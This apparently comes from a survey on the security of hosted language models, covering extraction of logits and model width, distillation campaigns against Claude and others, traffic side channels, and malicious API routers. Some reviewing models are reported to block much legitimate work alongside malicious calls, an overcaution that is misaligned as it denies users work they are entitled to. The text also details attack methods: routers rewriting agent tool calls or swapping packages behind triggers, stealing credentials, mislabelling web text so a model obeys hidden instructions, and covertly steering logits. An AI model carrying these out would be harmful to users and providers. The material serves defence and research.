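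Both companies changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The paper's suggestions included removing the bias option, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise, and refusing any request that combines a bias with log-probabilities. Refusing those requests makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a user with only the bias option can still find each logit by trial and error, using roughly four queries per logit instead of a quarter of a query. A developer can also disguise the model's width by adding dummy dimensions filled with random noise, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

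A year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering a bias and the log-probability of the single most likely token. A user could combine them to find the log-probability of any chosen token with a modest number of queries. The aim was to recover a hidden prompt, such as an operator's system prompt. The method again relies on the structure of $W$, which lets a set of $d$ log-probabilities stand in for the whole distribution. If the customer reports about the newest Gemini and GPT models are right, the method no longer works on them because they return no log-probabilities.

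*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies how much of a whole model such structure might reveal. It examines matrices of logits that cover many beginnings of a text and many continuations. If these matrices have a rank of at most $d$, the model is equivalent to a much simpler one that keeps a state of $d$ numbers and updates it by a linear rule, plus a constant, for each token. This is a mathematical result about learning, and nobody has used it to copy a commercial model.

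### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a service returns only text, a competitor can train a model on its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, distinguishes the original technique from current practice. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to match the teacher's full probability distribution, which hosted services don't release. Developers now mostly collect the teacher's text and train the student to predict it.

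Hiding logits makes each query less informative, but copying is still possible. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, someone who could see the probabilities would learn from one query that the top token has a probability of 0.67. Someone who sees only the sampled token would need to repeat the prompt about 340 times to estimate that figure to within 0.05. An imitator rarely needs the figure, though, because good answers are useful training data on their own. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that hides its reasoning. They translated the answers to make 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

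Reasoning text makes a model easier to copy. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model little about how to reach it, while the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and gives the student something to imitate at every step. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. He also thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning to users because it feared distillation.

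Competitors have tried to get such text by asking for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

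### How much does copying explain?

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it shortens development and lowers costs. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

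China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) also reports the Foreign Ministry's position that China's progress in AI comes from its own technological strength.

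The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials there defended distillation as standard practice. They were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

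Lambert objects that distillation contributes a smaller share of a model's final performance as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. Distillation helps most in the early stage, when a model learns from example answers. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The model has to generate those attempts itself, so a teacher's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, similarly argues that data from leading models gives a student model a very good start, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without it.

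Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is many times the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he calls quantity a crude measure, because some teacher models' outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse.

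The agencies write that Moonshot used significant amounts of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but natolambert thinks the timeline was too short for Fable 5 to have mattered. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. There is good evidence of large-scale copying, particularly Anthropic's account records, but much weaker support for the claim that copying is the core of Chinese development. Everyone who has taken a position also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and natolambert builds open models with synthetic data.

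### What the traffic gives away

Unlike distillers, an eavesdropper doesn't need access to the service. TLS hides a message's contents but not its length, since the encrypted version is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so packet sizes depend on token lengths, and the gaps between packets depend on the speed of the computation. Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of whole answers.

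*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could identify the topic of a conversation with a language model from packet sizes and timings alone. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 hosted models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, many times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% when the two groups are separated perfectly.

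McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, if one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 models without flagging any others. They advise caution because this estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller test. It would still worry a person who asks about a forbidden subject in a country that monitors its networks, because a censor could miss most of these conversations and still correctly identify some of the people having them.

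Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model from packet data alone with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as code generation or summarization, with 76.7% accuracy. When several AI agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and the tasks could still be detected from one agent's traffic.

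Those figures come from favorable conditions. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server and used 60 prompts, each repeated 100 times per model, and the classifier only had to choose among models and categories it had already seen. On the real internet, an observer would meet unfamiliar models and noisier connections. The researchers cite older work on recognizing websites from encrypted traffic, where laboratory results did not always hold up in real use.

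Providers can pad the messages with random text, send tokens in groups, or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured each defense on GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect:

| Defense | Classifier score before | Classifier score after | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing visible |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
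| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping worked much better on most other models and removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed. According to *NetEcho* (2025), this is partly because packets from one computation still arrive at steady intervals, which helps an observer estimate how many tokens each contains. After the warning from McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding, which Cloudflare had already adopted. The researchers judged that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that. Sending every packet at the same size and a constant rate would protect better, but it would waste bandwidth and slow the answers.

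A trusted execution environment doesn't help here, because shielding memory doesn't change how the packets look on the network.

Response times can also reveal information about other customers' prompts. Providers save work by keeping the KV cache of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins with the same words. The first token then arrives sooner, so a customer who sends guesses and measures the delay may discover how someone else's prompt begins. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes holding back the first token at the gateway so that a cached prompt appears to take as long as an uncached one. The GPU keeps working at full speed for other users, and the defense uses a record of past requests to distinguish systematic probing from normal use. In tests with 500 samples on three models, it made the attack little better than random guessing and delayed the first token less than competing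 defenses. A provider could also stop sharing the cache between customers, but would then have to repeat the computation.

### Countermeasures against extraction

The simplest defense against extraction and distillation is to return fewer fields. *What do your logits know?* (2026) compares how much information remains in the generated text, in short and long lists of logits, and in the activations. Even the top two logits can hold slightly more information than the text, and longer lists hold more. Removing the logit bias option as well would prevent honest users from using it to constrain the output.

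Summarizing the reasoning withholds more but gives less protection than it seems to. *Trace Inversion*, an earlier method described in *TraceForge* (2026), trains a model to generate plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. Student models trained on this generated reasoning did better than those trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than those trained on the original reasoning. The results were weaker for code, where the style and format did not match. *TraceForge* tries to fix this by generating reasoning in the student's style, since the aim is to produce useful training text, not to copy what the teacher wrote. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also distills without the teacher's reasoning, and *RECAST* (2026) assumes an interface that shows only the final answer.

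*RECAST* describes a more direct attack on the hidden text, in which researchers took the encrypted reasoning that services return to the user's program and replayed it to a weaker model, which revealed its content. Encryption therefore protects the reasoning only if no model that accepts the encrypted block reveals it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tests having the provider rewrite the reasoning before release so that people can still use it but student models learn less from it. A distiller could have another model rewrite the text again.

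One person can get around rate limits by using many accounts. To hide $d$, a service would have to stop each user from learning as many as $d$ logits for the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that the limit cannot depend on $d$ without revealing it, and that the service would need to record everyone's queries. Limits on ordinary answers are even harder to set, because a legitimate business may send millions of requests. According to Lawfare, Google reported a distillation campaign against Gemini that used only 100,000 requests.

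Account checks also address this weakness. Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups, whose programs fraudsters exploited most often. It also found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Banning one account did little because another replaced it.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the American agencies also recommend a defense in which providers may vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. This may well spoil the copied data. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would pay for one model and receive another, which is tampering unless the customer had agreed to it. The defense also makes an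 outsider's tests harder to interpret, because an evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts looks much like a distiller.

### A counter that nobody can roll back

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a stricter control on the richer outputs. S. Das, an independent inventor, published it in September 2026 as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and addressed it to the IETF group that works on remote attestation. The draft expires in March 2027 and has no standing as a standard.

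Das observes that attestation shows what software is running but doesn't determine whether a particular piece of information may leave. A customer with a valid account on an approved machine could still take far more than the contract allows. The draft therefore keeps each result inside the protected environment until a check at the exit point, which Das calls the "Finality Sink", confirms that this recipient may still receive this kind of output.

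In the draft's example, an evaluator may receive 100 detailed log-probability responses. A protected counter increases by one before each response is released. After the 100th, the exit point blocks any further responses, even if the model computes them. An attacker who controls the host might then restore an old copy of the virtual machine, whose software shows only 20 responses released. The counter must therefore be kept where restoring ordinary software cannot reset it. It must also prevent two simultaneous requests from both using the last remaining allowance.

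If such a cap allowed 100 responses, each containing one full list of logits, an evaluator could learn only that $d$ is at least 100, which is of little use for estimating $d$ in a model with thousands of dimensions. Evaluators could learn more by pooling their allowances, so the provider would have to decide whose requests to count together.

The hard part is closing every other exit, since the same data might leave through a debugging tool, a direct memory transfer or the link to another GPU. Das concedes that a software gateway alone gives less assurance than a check inside the attested hardware, and that anyone claiming to have closed the other exits needs evidence about the firmware and device settings. The draft allows releases in batches to address likely objections about speed, such as the delay from recording every token, but it supports this with design arguments rather than measurements.

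Das also excludes side channels and any answers the provider chooses to release. The scheme would not stop distillation from ordinary text or catch an insider who hid stolen weights in normal-looking answers. Detecting the hidden weights would require recomputing the answers.

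## Routers between the user and the model

The operator of a router can read the user's conversation, because the programmer has set the program to send requests to the router and the first encrypted connection ends there. Stricter use of TLS would not prevent this. For instance, a program that accepts only one particular certificate can confirm that it has reached the right router, but not what the router did with the message. Someone watching the network has less access than the operator and has to guess what a conversation is about from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

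People put up with this because routers are convenient. One account and one key give access to many providers, and the router can switch to another provider when one fails. Routers are also common where providers restrict direct access or charge a lot for it. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

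### Choosing an account and choosing a model

Most routers are brokers. The programmer names a model, and the router picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from services that decide which model should answer a question. If a broker returns an answer from a model other than the one requested, that substitution counts as tampering, whereas a service of the second kind is expected to choose the model.

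Fallbacks are somewhere between the two. A router may announce that it will try a second provider or model when the first times out, and users who accept those terms have accepted the change. Model developers also use fallbacks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. A customer who gets a poor answer through a router therefore can't conclude that the router cheated, since the developer may have switched models under its published policy.

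*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites audits that found routers making deceptive claims about which model was answering. In November 2026, researchers examined 20 relays by analyzing their answers. A router can do more harm when the program receiving the answer acts on it.

### What a dishonest router can do

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Agent Is Mine* what a dishonest router operator could do. They assume that the provider and the model are honest, so any harm comes from the router. They focus on agents, programs that carry out a model's instructions. To run a command, the model returns a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, and the agent's software executes it on the programmer's machine.

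The most direct attack is to rewrite the tool call. If the model returns a shell command that downloads an installer, the router can replace the web address with the attacker's. The altered message still has the right format, and the agent never receives the original to compare it with.

If a user blocks downloads from unfamiliar addresses, the router can change a software dependency instead. For example, it can change a command to install the Python package "requests" into one that installs "reqeusts", a name the attacker has already registered. The command still downloads from the usual registry, so the block doesn't stop it, and the malicious package stays on the machine for later sessions.

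A router can avoid detection by behaving normally until some trigger occurs, such as a certain keyword, a time of day or a number of requests. If the trigger is 50 requests, a tester who sends ten will find nothing wrong.

Finally, the router can copy secrets from the messages, including API keys and the contents of files the agent has read. The user can't detect this from the traffic, because the router leaves every message unchanged.

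### The study of 428 routers

To find out how often this happens, Liu and colleagues bought 28 paid routers from storefronts on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the procedure. For each router, the researchers opened an account, connected a coding agent inside an isolated test environment and gave it tasks that involve shell commands and package installation. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also planted credentials in the traffic, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that alert their owner when someone uses them.

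The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency under an attacker's control.

| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers waited for 50 requests before acting. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval (YOLO mode) and the project was written in Rust or Go. The wallet held less than $50.

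About 2% of the routers injected code. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could have missed other triggers, and a router that copied a credential without using it would have gone undetected. The figure is weak evidence about large commercial services, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free routers, and the study left out enterprise deployments. Only one of the 28 paid routers injected code, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a difference.

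### When the router is merely careless

An honest operator can also expose its users, through a stolen key or a badly secured server. Liu and colleagues tested both. For the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Crosley notes that the researchers couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key. Either way, whoever controls such a key may be able to read what other people send with it.

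For the other test, the researchers set up relay servers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The servers attracted more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and other services later routed their own customers' requests through them. The servers handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that an operator could have run shell commands through all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent executed tool calls without asking for approval, so an attacker running the servers would not have needed to disguise malicious commands carefully.

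These users probably did not know where their requests went. In an example from the study, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. The developer has entered only the reseller's address. Each company on the path can read and change the messages, and if one alters a tool call, the honest companies after it cannot detect the change.

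Users who run their own router avoid an unknown operator but still face other risks. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router, which stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token. He also describes a later LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the server send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

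### Checks on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that users can install without help from the router or the provider. One, a policy gate, blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. On the researchers' own synthetic samples, it blocked every rewritten command and every swapped dependency, and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knows about the gate can host the malicious file on an approved domain, or plant a script that a harmless-looking command runs later. In a simple test of such tactics, the attacker got past the gate every time.

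Another defense scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. With a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, it flagged 89% of plain rewritten commands but only about half of the dependency swaps and triggered attacks. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the dependency swaps. They also tested an append-only log of requests and responses, which helps an investigator work out which sessions passed through a bad router but doesn't prevent attacks. None of these tools has the provider's original answer, so they can only check whether the delivered one looks suspicious.

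The researchers also sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, and none of the agents checked whether the answer matched what the provider had sent. Almost all the altered calls arrived in a valid form, though a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped the agents from executing them.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026, researchers recorded coding agents working on three real software problems, then replayed the recorded answers with one malicious tool call inserted. They wrote 400 such calls by hand and tried each on all three problems, for 1,200 runs per setting. The simplest version replaced the whole answer with the malicious call. More careful versions rewrote the accompanying explanation or regenerated the answer so that the call looked like part of the task.

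Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls the router inserted in any of the settings tested. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and the router adds its call after the model has finished. Automatic review failed too, because the review requests went through the same router. Users would have had trouble noticing the inserted calls from the results, since the success rate on the original tasks fell by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points across four models running in Claude Code.

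The 0% figure describes agents that work unattended. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because human decisions would have complicated the measurements. The exact rates are also based on only three problems, with one run for each combination of problem and malicious call. But the mechanism is simple, so the main result probably holds for other agents with similar settings.

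The same researchers then added defenses to Claude Code. An approved list of domains and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, a far smaller share than the policy gate stopped in the earlier benchmark. This is probably because Liu and colleagues tested the gate on bad downloads and bad packages, whereas a quarter of the 400 calls here wrote buggy code, which often involves neither. The researchers also had a separate model review each call, connecting to it directly instead of through the router. It stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the type of injection. Some reviewing models also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and about half of the calls blocked by one of them were harmless.

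### AEGIS: a router that can't read the messages

Liu and colleagues concluded that somebody the client can trust has to vouch for the answer. The provider is the obvious choice, but users and router operators can't make providers add features. Xie and colleagues therefore tried to make the router itself trustworthy. Their system, AEGIS, published in June 2026, prevents the router's operator from accessing the text.

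AEGIS splits the router in two. The operator's ordinary machine does every job that doesn't require access to the text, including logins, choosing accounts, storing provider keys, billing and the management pages. A small enclave, a TEE built on AWS Nitro Enclaves, handles the text. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which forwards the request and the answer unchanged and holds the list of addresses it may send text to.

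Before first use, someone on the client's side reads the enclave's source code, or has a coding agent read it, and rebuilds the program. The rebuilt version should have the same measurement as the one the operator published. The operator also has to record each release in a public log, so that it cannot quietly give one customer a different version. After that, a session runs as follows:

1. A small program on the user's machine, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number.
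2. The enclave returns an attestation signed by the Nitro platform. It contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
3. The sidecar checks the signature, compares all three values with what it expects and confirms that debugging is off. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
4. If they all pass, the sidecar sends the prompt and the user's router key. The enclave passes the key and a few labels to the operator's machine, which replies with an account, a provider key and the name of a destination.
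5. The enclave looks up the address for that name in its own list and forwards the text unchanged. It passes the answer back piece by piece and reports only token counts, status and timing to the operator's machine.

Xie and colleagues stress that the client runs its checks before it sends the prompt. With the earlier attested gateways they compare, the client verifies only after it has sent the prompt and received an answer. Checking first also suits agents, which may act on the beginning of an answer before the end arrives. Every piece travels inside the verified connection, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a final signature to know that the operator hasn't changed it.

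The operator still has some influence in step 4 because it names the destination. The prototype accepts only three destinations, so the operator can convey at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per request through that choice. The text can go only to an address on the list. In one test, the researchers had the operator's machine report a different model from the one named in the user's request. The enclave forwarded the request unchanged, so a broker of this kind can't switch the model by editing the message.

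### How well AEGIS works

All four types of attack succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. Attempts to redirect the traffic or use an unapproved destination also failed, and a capture of the traffic on the operator's machine contained only ciphertext. Xie and colleagues chose these attacks themselves, but the result rests mainly on the design, since the operator never holds the plaintext it would have to change. Their mathematical proof of security assumes that the enclave's code leaks only the information on a stated list. They support this assumption with tests and code review but have not yet verified it by machine.

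The protection therefore depends on someone reading the code, so its size matters. The part that handles the text has 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the nearest comparable open-source gateway, which also chooses providers and handles payments inside its enclave, has 10,434. To test whether a coding agent could do the review, the researchers planted ten errors in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The researchers present this as a pilot, and it doesn't show that an agent would find a carefully hidden error.

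The router adds little delay. A short request takes a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer than it would without a router, and 3.7 of those come from the relay software, which would take the same time on an ordinary machine. The added delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. Opening a verified session adds 12 milliseconds. A model usually takes around a second to answer, so users would hardly notice the difference. All 300 test requests to real providers succeeded.

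The operator can still see a good deal:

- the length of the request and the answer, and the timing of each piece
- the customer's router key, the account and the provider
- token counts, errors and retries

Lengths and timing are more useful to a router operator than to an eavesdropper, because the operator is already on the network path and can send known text through its own accounts to train a model that guesses the content of other people's answers. AEGIS may even remove some protection. Its enclave repackages the answer for the user, so any padding the provider added to its packets is lost between the enclave and the user. Xie and colleagues suggest adding padding inside the enclave, where the operator could not turn it off, but they haven't built this.

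AEGIS also assumes that the provider and the model are honest and that the enclave hardware is sound. The provider receives the prompt in plain text and could log it or answer with another model. One of the prototype's three destinations is OpenRouter, itself a router, which can read the text sent to it. Xie and colleagues describe a version in which the enclave would forward text only to another attested router, but the prototype doesn't do this.

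### Signed answers and signed records

A signature from the provider would protect the answer no matter how many routers it passes through. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool name and arguments, the reason the answer ended and a random number chosen by the client. The agent would check the signature before executing anything. They compare the scheme to DKIM, the signatures that mail servers attach to email. They knew of no major provider that offers such signatures for tool calls.

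Such a signature proves that the tool call is the one the provider sent. It doesn't protect secrets in the prompt, because the router reads them before the provider can act. The proposed fields also omit the prompt, so a router could change the question and return a correctly signed answer to the changed version. AEX, a scheme that Wang and Tian cite, addresses this by signing the relation between request and output. Both approaches need cooperation from whoever serves the model, and a provider has little reason to do extra work for customers of a reseller it may not approve of.

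Wang and Tian's own system requires nothing from the provider. It addresses whether the router followed the customer's rules about where a request may go, a question AEGIS leaves to the operator. An enclave again handles the text, but here it also carries out the routing decisions. The customer sends a contract with each request. The contract lists the providers, models and addresses the router may use, which of them it must try first, which failures permit a fallback, how many attempts it may make, and the prices. The enclave allows only what both the contract and the operator's policy permit.

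Suppose the contract requires provider A first and permits B only after a failure such as a timeout. The customer's software accepts an answer from B if A timed out, but rejects it if the router went straight to B, even though B is on the list. It can check this because the enclave signs a record at the end, with every attempt, the token counts the provider reported and a hash of the full answer. The enclave also calculates what the customer should pay from the token counts and the agreed prices, and includes the amount in the record.

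Suppose a million tokens cost a hypothetical 5 dollars for new input, 50 cents for cached input and 25 dollars for output. A request with 2,000 new input tokens, 8,000 cached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens then costs 1 cent for new input, 0.4 cents for cached input and 2.5 cents for output, or 3.9 cents in total. The customer can compare that figure with the bill.

Unlike AEGIS, this system sends part of its evidence after the answer. Text can appear on the screen as it arrives, but an agent should wait for the record before taking any irreversible action that requires a completed, confirmed answer. An operator can also withhold the record, which leaves the customer with an unconfirmed answer. The record can also reveal information about the request, because the operator stores it and it contains a hash of the request. If the operator suspects that the prompt was one of two candidates,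 it can hash both and see which one matches.

Wang and Tian measured an added delay of 0.442 milliseconds and a peak throughput 79% that of an ordinary gateway, but on a single laptop-class computer without an enclave. In a separate trial on AWS Nitro, 30 live requests succeeded, but each had only one permitted route, so the fallback rules have been shown to work only with simulated providers. The record shows that the enclave requested a model by name from a particular provider, but it can't establish which model the provider ran, and its token counts are the provider's own. To check the model itself, a customer needs evidence from the machine that runs it.

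## The host machine and its operator

Unlike a router, which can alter only the messages that pass through it, a host operator can also alter the model. Whoever controls the host can change its operating system and hypervisor, and usually its disks and network connections. This may be the model's developer, a cloud company that rents out the machine, or an intruder with a stolen administrator password. On an ordinary machine they all have the same power, so a user protected only against outsiders must still trust the operator to be honest.

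### What the operator can read

A model's weights start as files on a disk. The serving software loads them into main memory and copies them to the GPUs, where they stay while the service runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that on an unprotected host the weights, prompts, generated tokens and KV cache also cross the wiring between the chips unencrypted, so the operator can read them there as well as in memory.

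Encrypting the disk helps only while the service is off, because the serving software needs the key to start, and an administrator who can read memory can also read the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even if the cloud company's staff are kept out of the virtual machine, they can still shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's service, including its security policy, through administrative interfaces called the control plane.

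A copy of the memory reveals the conversations in progress when it was made, but stolen weights remain useful indefinitely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would need hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal.

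### What the operator can change

An operator can change any part of the deployment configuration. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) examines changes, undisclosed to users, that steer a model's answers toward a political or commercial position. The table gives one possible consequence of changing each part, and its examples of steering follow Camargo's.

| What the operator changes | Possible consequence |
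|---|---|
| Weights | A copy fine-tuned to favor one vendor recommends it even when the system prompt is empty |
| Numerical precision | Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their memory to a quarter, and the model may make more mistakes on hard problems |
| Chat template (the code that labels each speaker's text for the model) | Text from a web page reaches the model labeled as the user's words, so the model obeys instructions hidden in it |
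| System prompt | A hidden line makes the assistant mention the faults of a rival product and omit the sponsor's |
| Activations | A vector added inside the network makes answers about regulation dwell on compliance costs instead of consumer protection |
| Logits | The sponsor's product becomes the most likely recommendation, though competitors still appear |
| Sampler | A lower temperature raises the chance of the model's favorite answer, for example from 67% to 87% |
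| Filters | With the developer's misuse filter off, the service answers requests for working malware |

Changes to the logits are hard to notice. Suppose a user asks for accounting software, and the model would name product A with a probability of 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Before the software draws a token, the operator adds an adjustment to each logit. Camargo writes the result as

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

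where $s(w)$ is the score that the operator's rule gives to token $w$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule applies. Adding 0.69 to B's logit doubles its weight, and subtracting 0.92 from A's multiplies its weight by 0.4. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the service now names B three times as often as A. The weights file is unchanged, and there is no hidden prompt for a user to extract.

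Another company might serve an unsteered model whose training gave it those same probabilities, and nobody could distinguish the two services by their answers. Camargo proves this in general. Let $P$ be the model's own probabilities and $Q$ any target that is zero wherever $P$ is zero. Adding $\ln(Q/P)$ to each logit then reproduces $Q$ exactly. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can show that the service differs from it, but the answers don't reveal which part of the configuration the operator changed. Timing measurements, log-probabilities or controlled comparisons may narrow the possibilities.

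An operator could also set $\lambda$ separately for each user, according to how receptive the person seems. An auditor's new account might then receive neutral answers while other customers receive steered ones.

Camargo shows only that this is feasible and offers no evidence that a major provider does any of it. The feasibility is hard to dispute, since researchers have steered models through their activations without changing the weights. Watermarking systems, which make AI text recognizable, also already adjust token probabilities while largely preserving quality.

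### From curious administrators to state services

How much protection a host needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
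| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
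| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

A curious administrator counts as an insider, a threat that falls under SL3. RAND states that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A provider that has reached SL2 therefore offers little reassurance to a customer who worries about the cloud company's own staff.

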